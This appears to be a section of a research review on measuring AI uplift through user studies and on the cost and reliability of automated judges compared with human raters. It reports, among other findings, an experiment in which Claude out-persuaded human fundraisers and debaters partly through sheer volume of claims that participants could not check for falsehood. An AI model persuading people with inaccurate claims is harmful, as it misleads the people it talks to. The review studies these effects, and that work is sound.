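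Evidence on how to stop participants from cheating by using AI is mixed. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30% of workers on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, used language models for a summarising task. According to the same estimate, restricting copying and pasting halved this. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), asking Prolific workers to avoid AI seemed to eliminate its use, but the researchers could not be certain which answers came from a model. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers issued laptops and phones and blocked AI tools on them. This is a much stronger safeguard, but the equipment costs money and participants no longer work as they normally would.

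Skill with AI also differs between people and changes over time. One practitioner expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first but perhaps to succeed after six months of learning. Researchers can teach participants to use the system, as the biology researchers did with their AI group, but the trial then measures the combined effect of AI and training. They could instead test whether experienced users benefit more than novices, but according to the guidelines, this takes about four times as many people as measuring the average effect, so the audit firm would need about 1,360 analysts instead of 340.

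Finally, the model tested in a trial may no longer be in use by the time the results appear. Researchers can rerun a set of test questions on a new model within hours, but a new trial needs new participants. Some practitioners proposed shared libraries of tasks so that each team would not have to invent its own. Teams would still have to recruit participants, and the control group would still change as people got used to AI and ordinary software came to include it.

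### Measuring each step

A single yes/no result can fail to show where an AI system helps. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five could use ChatGPT and the internet, and five could use only the internet. The work took three days, and each person could make two attempts.

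In the end, tests confirmed the protein for three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other. The daily results were more informative. On the first attempt, all five people with ChatGPT and four of the five without it passed day one. On day two, when they had to grow the bacteria to the right density and trigger protein production, three of the five with ChatGPT passed, compared with one of the remaining four without it. If ChatGPT helped, it probably did so mainly on day two, but chance could easily explain a gap that size, and staff helped people who got stuck.

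The researchers recommend dividing a task into segments, letting everyone attempt each segment even if they failed the one before, and recording their mistakes. They also argue that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such studies because people and circumstances vary too much. This argument is less convincing, because variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, and without some statistical test nobody can tell whether the AI helped or the result was due to chance.

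The audit firm can use both approaches by registering the number of errors found as its main outcome and also recording whether each analyst looked at the right entry, noticed that it was wrong, explained why and proposed the correct figure. If the assistant helped analysts notice errors but not explain them, the firm would know what to teach. A yes/no test of whether analysts found all 20 errors might show no differences between them, because everyone could fail it.

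Segments also have a drawback. Someone who gets a fresh start on day two is no longer affected by mistakes from day one, so the results don't show how many people would have finished the whole job unaided.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also think trials like theirs are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. They suggest running one large trial to find the steps where AI helps, then building an automated test of those steps for later models. Such a test would be cheap to repeat, but it could miss a new model's ability to help with other steps.

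### Why there are so few trials

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about the obstacles to research with human participants, and interviewed 17. The biggest obstacles, rated from 0 to 4, were lack of time (2.6), funding (2.3) and participants (1.8). One interviewee lost a grant and had to give up a study that would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. These are two people's estimates for very different projects, but they help explain why a researcher might choose a benchmark instead of a user study.

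Interviewees also described delays in ethics review and advisers who discouraged them from working with human participants. The survey may understate this reluctance, because people who see little value in such research were probably less likely to respond.

Some interviewees also doubted the existing trials. A policy manager called trials of how people interact with AI "really methodologically poorly designed". Better designs would address that criticism but cost more. The audit firm, for example, would have to recruit 140 more analysts to detect the same gain of 1.6 errors at a threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05.

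## What have user studies found?

Some user studies have found that language models that do very well in tests make little difference to the people who use them, while others have found large benefits. Users have sometimes been wrong about whether they were benefiting.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

By 2025, leading language models had outperformed experts on several written biology tests, including tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested whether such models also helped beginners do practical work. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks without human guidance. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use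 the internet alone. The models ran without safety filters. Before the assignment, all participants had four hours of training in using language models.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates, called the risk ratio, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of people would succeed without AI, that interval means between under 2% and about 17% would succeed with it, so the models could have been a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

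The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from these models, such as a fivefold rise in success, but not against a doubling.

More detailed measures mostly favoured AI. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The difference was larger and significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. However, people already knew their group when they decided whether to keep attending, so random assignment no longer fully protects this comparison from selection bias.

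In an unplanned analysis, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but this trial alone can't establish it.

Participants' conversations with the models help explain why strong test results did not lead to more success. People could get usable step-by-step instructions for a routine procedure, but another task depended on exact details, which the models often got wrong. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the control group but was no more likely to request the right ones. A beginner probably couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, because the models explained both equally fluently.

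Participants in the AI group failed despite their effort. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images for the models to examine. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A beginner may need to watch a skilled person's movements, which a written answer conveys poorly. Experts who graded only the models' answers might have caught errors, but they would not have learned whether a beginner could ask the right question or carry out a correct answer by hand.

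### Expert-level output with little added benefit

A model's instructions can also be excellent without adding much to what people could find for themselves. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a pre-release test of whether an unnamed model would help non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the researchers were at Amazon when they did the work.

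The 527 participants had little or no specialist training. One group wrote plans with the model, another used internet search alone, and a third used search on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model, and another expert joined when two scores were far apart.

An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan with the model and when they revised one. The researchers confirmed material uplift in one of the four fields. They then changed the model and retested it, and it no longer exceeded their thresholds.

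Experts rated the model's instruction as expert level or better in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the field, which was above the researchers' 10% threshold in all four fields. These ratings alone would have shown a developer that the model could explain the material well, but not whether it gave people an advantage over a search engine.

The model may still have helped people in the three fields without confirmed uplift, because the researchers' rule was strict. It excluded smaller improvements and those that appeared only when people revised a plan. No group revised its plans with search alone, so revised plans may have improved partly because people had a second day to think. The rule reduced this problem by also requiring an improvement in plans written with the model from the start, which an extra day could not explain.

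This study measured performance less directly than the biology trial did, because it relied on experts' estimates of how well a plan would work, and nobody could safely check those estimates.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in the first half of 2025.

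The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. For a task that takes an hour without AI, these averages correspond to an expected time of 46 minutes with AI, an estimated time of 48 minutes afterwards, and an actual time of 71 minutes.

The programmers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times they actually took, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and outside experts misjudged it by more. Economists predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

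Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to its code. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers knew unwritten rules about them that the AI lacked. Some programmers found working with AI less tiring, which may have made it feel faster.

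Grading only the AI's code could have led to a more favourable conclusion, because the grade wouldn't include the time a programmer spends asking for the code and repairing it. In preliminary tests, AI agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the central part of a solution correctly, although they tended to leave out documentation and tests.

With only 16 programmers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR, where the researchers worked, later gave a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The result also depends on a statistical adjustment, because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be somewhat harder. Before that adjustment, they took 34% longer on average. Becker and colleagues tried other methods and still found a slowdown, but they warn against applying it to other settings. AI might well save time on a small new project or on code that a programmer has never seen.

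### The 2026 follow-up

Programmers' tools changed quickly after that trial. More of them began using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a task in many steps. In the larger trial that METR started in August 2025, the results leaned towards a time saving:

| Programmers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the original trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
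| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals are consistent with no effect. The estimates are probably too low because programmers held back tasks they wanted to do with AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would cut the time for three of them by 70% and for the other seven by 10%, so it would save 28% of her time overall. If she keeps the first three out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%.

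Some programmers also left tasks unfinished when randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, leaving them out would make working without AI look faster than it was. Another problem was that programmers often did something else while an agent worked, then found it hard to say how long they had spent on the original task.

METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The two results, 19% more time with AI and later 18% less, are hard to compare directly because only ten of the original programmers returned and they may have chosen different kinds of tasks.

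The programmers' reluctance to work without AI does not prove that it saved them time. In the first trial, programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had not. If some programmers in the second trial were also mistaken, the tasks they held back may not have been the ones on which AI helped most, and the bias could be smaller than METR fears. To find out, researchers would have to time people on those tasks.

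### Reproducing published research

A small study with a newer model found a clear time saving. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the task of running a published paper's code to see whether it gives the published result, which many scientists find tedious. CORE-Bench tests how well AI agents do this alone. Several agents had come close to a perfect score, so their results no longer differed much. The researchers wanted to know whether such an agent would also save a person time.

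Five people each attempted ten of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences, five with an agent running GPT-5.4 and five with ordinary web search and no AI. At least one person attempted each paper in each condition. The sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with it. The researchers' standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.7 if their statistical model used the logarithm of time, as such models usually do.

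The measured time saving may be too low because the researchers stopped sessions after three hours. Five of the 25 sessions without AI reached that limit, compared with none of the 25 with it. In 19 of the sessions with AI, the agent did nearly all the work apart from two set-up steps that the researchers had reserved for people, so the participant could probably have spent much of that time on something else.

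The agent's benchmark score could not have shown how much time people would save, because it doesn't measure how long they take when working alone. The session records also showed that the agent reported more obstacles than the participants did, but it fully or partly resolved all but two of its 114, while the participants left 11 of their 60 unresolved.

All five participants were authors of the paper. They knew when they had the agent and may have hoped to show that it helped, so they could have worked more slowly without it, even unintentionally. An outside team should repeat the study with participants who have no stake in the result.

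The researchers also measured speed without independently checking whether the reproductions were correct. A person who lets an agent do the work may learn less about the paper, which would matter to a scientist who planned to build on the code but perhaps not to a journal editor who only wanted to check a table.

### Persuasion and real donations

AI can also affect people who are not using it to do a job. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments. One experiment measured donations as well as opinions, because other research had found that a conversation can change people's opinions without changing their behavior.

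Participants in the donation experiment had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, or instead had one about a neutral topic. The fundraisers came from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Afterwards, participants could donate any part of their £1 participation bonus to the charity.

People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. The difference between the AI and the fundraisers was 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who donated gave more.

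The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the fundraisers, but that ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence. The control group had only 341 people, and the fundraisers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI's lead stayed at 14.7 pence, the AI would have been about 11 times as effective at the lower end and a little over twice as effective at the upper end.

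AI also changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did in an experiment on British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The debaters had chosen the questions and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could produce. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI and studied its answers. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

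Experts who graded the AI's messages for accuracy might not have predicted these results. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at detecting false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

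The effects had faded substantially when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. When people made a new decision about giving, about four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the fundraisers.

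The donation result applies to strangers who had agreed to a text conversation and were giving away part of a small bonus. Fundraisers may do better in person, where they can use their voice and respond to facial expressions. People may also be more careful with their own money.

### When ratings, beliefs and results disagree

Scores for a model's own work were a better guide in some studies than in others:

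| Study | What scores or opinions suggested | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Biology beginners | Models beat experts on written tests | No clear difference in completing the core tasks |
| Attack planning | Expert-level instruction in four fields | Material uplift in one field |
| Programmers, early 2025 | Users believed they had saved 20% of their time | Tasks took 19% longer |
| Reproducing papers | An agent with the same model scored 97% on CORE-Bench | Work without AI took about twice as long |
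| Donations | Participants rated AI above fundraisers on all 14 questions about persuasion | AI raised more money |

Scores seem to predict a benefit best when the system can do nearly the whole job, as the agent usually did when it reproduced papers. They are less useful when a person has to carry out the instructions by hand or repair the output, because the score leaves out that work. They also don't measure what people could have achieved with a search engine. Five studies are too few to establish this as a rule, but they give organisers a reason to record how much of a task the person still has to do.

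People's opinions about how much AI helped were unreliable. Programmers who had used AI for many hours were wrong about whether it saved them time. In the biology trial, people who had AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A company deciding whether to buy an AI system may be in the same position as that control group, since its staff have not yet discovered where the system fails.

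Self-reports were more accurate in the donation experiment, where people gave higher ratings to the more effective persuader. But participants could not reliably tell when that persuader was wrong. Physicians can similarly be satisfied with answers that cite publications that do not exist. Users can report whether an assistant was pleasant or tiring to use, but to learn whether it makes junior analysts faster or more accurate, the audit firm should time them and check their work.

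### Which results may be out of date?

AI companies have released newer models since all of these studies. The slowdown among programmers is the result most likely to be out of date, because it came from early 2025 models and METR expects that AI was helping programmers more a year later. The finding is still useful as a warning about self-reports, although programmers may judge newer tools more accurately.

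The biology trial is also a weak guide to current risk. Newer models may make fewer of the detailed mistakes that held participants back, and people may have become better at using them, although improvements in written answers may help less with a beginner's manual skill. A developer should not use the mid-2025 result to argue that a much stronger model is safe.

Better models are less likely to overturn the positive results. An agent that already halves the time needed to reproduce a paper should not become slower with a better model. AI's lead in persuasion could grow, and a newer model might beat expert debaters even at human speed. But people may become more suspicious of AI's arguments as they see more of them, so researchers would need to repeat the experiments to learn how the lead has changed.

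The published studies may not be typical. Of the 16 uplift studies that practitioners described to Paskov and colleagues, nine were public and four were under review. The practitioners did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. If researchers are more likely to withhold a study when it finds that AI gives people dangerous help, the public evidence will make AI look safer than it is.

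## What does human evaluation cost compared with automated grading?

An automated judge can grade an answer for about 12 cents, while an expert may charge more than $100 an hour. The difference in the total cost of an evaluation can be much smaller, because organisers also have to pay for writing the tasks and rubric and for recruiting and training raters, however many ratings they collect.

A project in Rwanda published prices for most of its steps. For Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, 101 community health workers, who provide frontline care with limited training, recorded medical questions like those they meet at work. Nurses screened the questions, linguists corrected the transcripts, and doctors and senior nurses wrote answers. Other doctors then rated some of these answers alongside answers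 from five language models. Multiplying each price by the number of items gives these approximate totals:

| Step | Price per item | Items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses screen questions | $0.48 | 7,143 | $3,400 |
| Linguists correct transcripts | $1.13 | 5,609 | $6,300 |
| Clinicians write answers | $3.80–5.43 | 5,609 | $21,000–30,000 |
| Doctors rate answers | $9.17 | about 3,000 | $28,000 |

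The first three steps together cost more than the rating, partly because the doctors rated answers to only 524 of the questions. The totals leave out the health workers' smartphones and the researchers' own time. Testing another model would require no new questions, but having doctors rate its 524 answers would cost about $4,800.

Preparation also takes time. The health workers spent three weeks recording questions, and the nurses spent another three sorting them. Ethics review can delay a study without adding much to its cost, although Rwanda's ethics committee exempted this one.

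### What expert raters charge

Mercor, which hires experts to train and grade AI systems, claimed in January 2026 to pay them an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). By September the average was $111, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* on the Swedish news site Dagens PS. The increase may reflect more specialised work as well as higher pay for the same work.

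Pay varies widely between professions. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, an Arabic newspaper report, give some of the highest rates.

| Work or profession | Hourly pay in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI trainers of all kinds, average | $31 | Dagens PS |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
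| Lawyers | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Doctors | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Psychiatry experts | up to $350 | Al Bayan |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Venture capital partners | up to $1,000 | Al Bayan |

Apart from the $31 average, these are advertised rates, and many of the jobs combine grading with other training work. Dagens PS mentions reports of data labellers earning as little as €3 an hour, far less than the advertised rates.

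An organisation that buys ratings usually pays more than the rater receives. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that contractors' pay makes up 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At that share, an expert who earns $111 an hour would cost the buyer about $160 to $185 an hour.

### Pricing GDPval

GDPval uses 1,980 comparisons per system, nine for each of 220 tasks. At just over an hour each, they take about 2,000 expert hours. OpenAI has not published the cost, but those hours would cost $80,000 at an assumed $40 an hour and $222,000 at Mercor's average of $111 an hour.

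Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated that an expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages for the occupations. If every comparison cost that much, evaluating one system would cost about $170,000. Experts probably worked faster when they saw the same task again, which would lower the total, but the researchers acknowledge that median wages are likely to understate what such experienced people earn.

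At $40 to $111 an hour, grading all seven systems in the 2025 test would cost between $560,000 and $1.55 million. Graders could rank several systems' work together, which may have saved some reading time. The researchers valued the human work that the systems competed against at $361 per task, or about $79,000 for the set. This is a fixed cost because the same work can be reused to test every later system.

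Human grading could take little calendar time, because with five graders in each of 44 occupations, each person would make nine comparisons per system, or about two days' work. Finding 220 suitable people who are free in the same week is harder. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports that an automated judge scored a clinical summary in 22 seconds. At that speed, 1,980 comparisons would take 12 hours if run one after another and much less if many ran at once, although GDPval's spreadsheets and videos would probably take longer to score than a summary.

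### Doctors and automated judges in Rwanda

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) used the Rwandan doctors' ratings to test whether language models could have done the rating instead. The six doctors, who came from one district hospital and had three to five years' experience, worked in two groups of three. In each group, two doctors separately scored up to six answers per question, from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria such as likelihood of harm and understanding of local context. The third doctor then led a discussion of any scores more than one point apart. The researchers dropped 18 of the 524 questions because the doctors could not settle their differences.

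Five models scored the same answers using the same rubric and four examples of human scores. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.1, cost 12.2 cents per answer in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. The doctors' fee of $9.17 per answer was 75 times as high. If both scoring doctors received that fee for each answer, human scoring cost about 150 times as much as Opus 4.1.

The AI judges were much cheaper than the doctors but often scored differently. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as matching the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude matched the doctors on four of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two (only one, according to the paper's discussion), Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was more lenient than the doctors on eight criteria, while GPT-5 was harsher on eight.

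A weighted average of three judges matched the doctors on five criteria. The researchers chose the weights using the same doctors' scores, so the average might match doctors less well on new answers.

No judge matched the doctors on demographic bias. The doctors found bias in some answers, but nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score. A health ministry that relied on these judges could conclude that a system treated all patients fairly when local doctors would disagree.

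A match only means that the average scores were close, so the raters may still have disagreed about individual answers. The average weighted kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two judges. The judges' higher agreement with one another is therefore not evidence that they were right. Discussion probably raised the figure for the doctors.

Some of the disagreement arose because answer length affected the judges' scores more than the doctors'. An answer one standard deviation longer than average had 1.2 times the odds of a higher score from the doctors, compared with 2.6 times from Claude and 3.4 times from Gemini. The doctors were also biased, towards answers written by people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may sometimes differ from the doctors because its score is closer to the truth. They also used a simple prompt, and adding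 Rwandan clinical guidelines might have improved the judges' scoring.

Automated judges are still attractive at a national scale. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked an AI system one question every working day, having doctors check the answers would cost over $13 million a year even at a tenth of the study's fee, according to Rutunda and colleagues. Claude could check them all for about $1.8 million. Doctors paid the full fee could check a random 1% for about $1.4 million, which would be enough to monitor average quality but would miss most dangerous answers.

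### Checking the judge

Organisers can't know whether an automated judge is good enough without some human ratings to compare it with. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) prices such a check for medical text at five minutes per rating and $500 an hour, or about $42 per rating. Fifty ratings would cost $2,083. In the paper's example, choosing items more carefully gives the same accuracy with 25 ratings and saves $1,042. That saving is an average, and the paper's selection method beat random selection in only 54% of single trials.

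Fifty ratings also give only a rough estimate of how often a judge agrees with the experts. If it agrees on 40 of 50 items, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. An organiser who needs a narrower range has to pay for more ratings.

The check can also go out of date if the judge is updated or has to grade a different system. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues found in *Who Judges the Judge?* that automated judgements of French medical answers varied with the model that wrote them. GDPval's automated grader agreed less with experts about work from OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because it was based on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own output.

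Automated graders' agreement with experts can also change with the task or language. In Rwanda, MedGemma's scores were 0.24 points further from the doctors' in Kinyarwanda than in English, and GPT-5's were 0.12 points further. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports close agreement with physicians on patients' questions about medical procedures, but still calls for further validation in other settings.

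Some items may need human raters every time. GDPval excluded 12 of its 220 tasks from automated grading because, for example, the grader had no internet access or could not run the necessary software. At nine comparisons per task, that leaves 108 human comparisons for each new system.

Suppose an accountant charges $30 to rate a tour report and an automated judge costs 12 cents. The firm checks the judge on 200 reports, for $6,000. If it wants to test only one system on 200 reports, the judge saves nothing, because the accountants have already rated every report. If it tests ten systems on 200 reports each, the costs are:

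| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accountants rate everything | $60,000 |
| Judge, checked once on 200 reports | $6,240 |
| Judge, checked again on 50 reports for each later system | $19,740 |
| Judge, checked on all 200 reports for every system | $60,240 |

The firm saves most by never repeating the check, but then it can't tell whether the judge misgrades the tenth system's reports. Checking 50 reports per new system costs more but still saves about two-thirds of the accountants' bill.

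### The cost of a user study

An automated judge can score participants' work in a user study but cannot replace the participants. The audit firm's study, which needed 340 analysts for three hours each, would take 1,020 analyst hours. At $60 an hour, that would cost about $61,000, excluding recruitment and scoring. This is less than the $80,000 for grading one system on GDPval at $40 an hour, but the study would answer only one question about one assistant.

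Published budgets for such studies are hard to find, apart from isolated cases such as the abandoned $300,000 study that Bo and colleagues heard about. Longer studies can cost far more than the audit firm's study because participants may need equipment, training and weeks of supervision.

### Cost per correct decision

Patwardhan and colleagues' cost figures for doing GDPval's tasks, not grading them, show how a low unit price can mislead. GPT-4o produced its work at less than one five-thousandth of an expert's cost. But someone has to review that work and redo the task if the work isn't good enough. With review and redoing included, using GPT-4o cost about 11% more than giving the task straight to the expert. The expert's work cost 474 times as much as GPT-5's before these additions, but only 1.18 times as much after them.

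Cheap ratings can be a false economy in the same way, because organisers buy ratings to help make decisions. A better measure is the cost per correct decision, which is the cost of grading plus the cost of mistakes, divided by the number of correct decisions. Without the cost of mistakes, tossing a coin, which is free and right half the time, would cost nothing per correct decision.

Suppose the firm tests 20 systems that write tour reports. Ten are sound, and ten lump foreign tax in with ordinary costs. The automated judge grades 1,000 reports from each system for $120. It gives high scores for tidy layout and approves all ten sound systems and eight of the faulty ones. Accountants rate 100 reports from each system for $3,000. They approve all ten sound systems and one faulty one. Each faulty system the firm adopts costs it $50,000 in corrections and lost clients.

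| | Automated judge | Accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per rating | $0.12 | $30 |
| Total cost of grading | $2,400 | $60,000 |
| Faulty systems approved | 8 | 1 |
| Cost of those mistakes | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Correct decisions | 12 | 19 |
| Cost per correct decision | about $33,500 | about $5,800 |

The automated judge's ratings are 250 times cheaper than human ratings, but each correct decision costs almost six times as much. Buying more of its ratings would not help, because it would keep overlooking the tax. The Rwandan judges had the same problem with demographic bias.

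The result depends on how much a wrong approval costs. If adopting a faulty system cost the firm only $2,000, perhaps because an accountant corrected every report before it reached a client, the judge's cost per correct decision would fall to about $1,500, compared with $3,300 for the accountants. The firm should therefore estimate the cost of a wrong approval before deciding who will grade.

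## When can an automated judge stand in for human raters?

The usual argument for replacing human raters is that they disagree with each other, so it seems unfair to expect an automated judge to agree with them more often than they do. By this reasoning, if two accountants give the same verdict on only 80% of tour reports, a judge that matches each of them on 80% would be as good as a third accountant, and it might cost 12 cents a report.

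OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agrees with human experts nearly as closely as they agree with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues trained it to compare pieces of work as the experts did. Its agreement with the experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% among the experts themselves, and both figures give half credit for near misses. If chance agreement is 50%, the grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. The researchers still recommend using human experts because they don't consider the grader a full substitute.

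Two medical benchmarks offer stronger support for using automated judges. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025), who built HealthBench, compared GPT-4.1's grading on the shared criteria with physicians' grading. The model did better than the average physician in five of the seven areas they tested. In *MedHELM* (2025), Bedi, Cui and colleagues had a panel of language models score answers that clinicians had also scored. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 between the panel and the clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians.

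But the MedHELM comparison also shows that this standard can be easy to meet. BERTScore measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text, not whether the medicine is right. It reached 0.44, so it too agreed with clinicians slightly better than they agreed with one another. Each clinician's scores contain personal noise, and an automated measure may add less. When experts disagree a lot, a judge can therefore pass the test without sharing much of their knowledge.

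### Errors that lean one way

Suppose an accountant passes 50 of 100 tour reports. A second accountant and an automated judge each agree with her verdicts on 80 of the 100.

| | Second accountant | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as the first accountant | 80 | 80 |
| Passes a report she fails | 10 | 20 |
| Fails a report she passes | 10 | 0 |
| Reports passed | 50 | 70 |

The two accountants report the same pass rate because the second accountant's disagreements cancel out. The judge's disagreements all raise the pass rate, by a total of 20 points.

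In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) found much larger gaps in real marks when seven models graded 56 undergraduate projects that teaching assistants had already marked.

| Model | Correlation with teaching assistants' marks | Average difference, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | −41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.71 | −21.3 |
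| GPT-6 Luna | 0.70 | −40.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.69 | −10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.68 | −26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | −48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | 0.46 | −6.3 |

Opus 5.5's marks correlated best with the teaching assistants' marks but were 41 points lower on average. Haiku 4.5 came closest to the teaching assistants' average but was the worst at telling good projects from bad ones. A university that chose its grader by correlation would pick Opus 5.5, and a student with a typical mark of 80 would get about 39. Averaging the marks of all seven models would still give results about 28 points too low, because every model was stricter than the teaching assistants.

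The teaching assistants may have been too generous. The models also marked these projects without a record of whether the code ran, and Alexander doesn't report how well two teaching assistants agreed. The comparison therefore shows that changing the grader can change the standard, even when both graders rank the projects similarly, but it doesn't prove that the models' marks were wrong.

Alexander also tested whether the models detected specific faults. He took one high-scoring AI-written project, planted a different fault in each of seven copies, and had every model grade each copy three times. When the project used invented data and described them as downloaded, six of the seven models gave it zero, while Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%. The other six faults barely changed the marks; a false headline result, for example, lowered the average only from 95% to 92%. The test covered only one project,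 but a teaching assistant who caught the false result would probably have taken off more than three points.

### Accepting a score and giving the same score

Organisers sometimes ask experts whether an automated score is acceptable, which is a much easier test to pass than whether the experts would have given the same score themselves. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to an automated judge that graded answers to business school case questions.

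Three annotators with experience grading such work each wrote their own rubric for a question and scored an AI system's answer. They saw the automated rubric and the judge's score and reasoning only afterwards. They rated 96% of the judge's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of comparisons they preferred the judge's score to their own or considered the two equivalent.

The judge did less well when compared with the annotators' own earlier scores. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly the judge and the annotators ordered the answers, was 0.54, and the judge was 6.4 points more lenient on average. It came within ten points of an annotator's score 40% of the time, while two annotators came that close to each other 47% of the time, so the judge almost passes the usual test for replacing a human rater.

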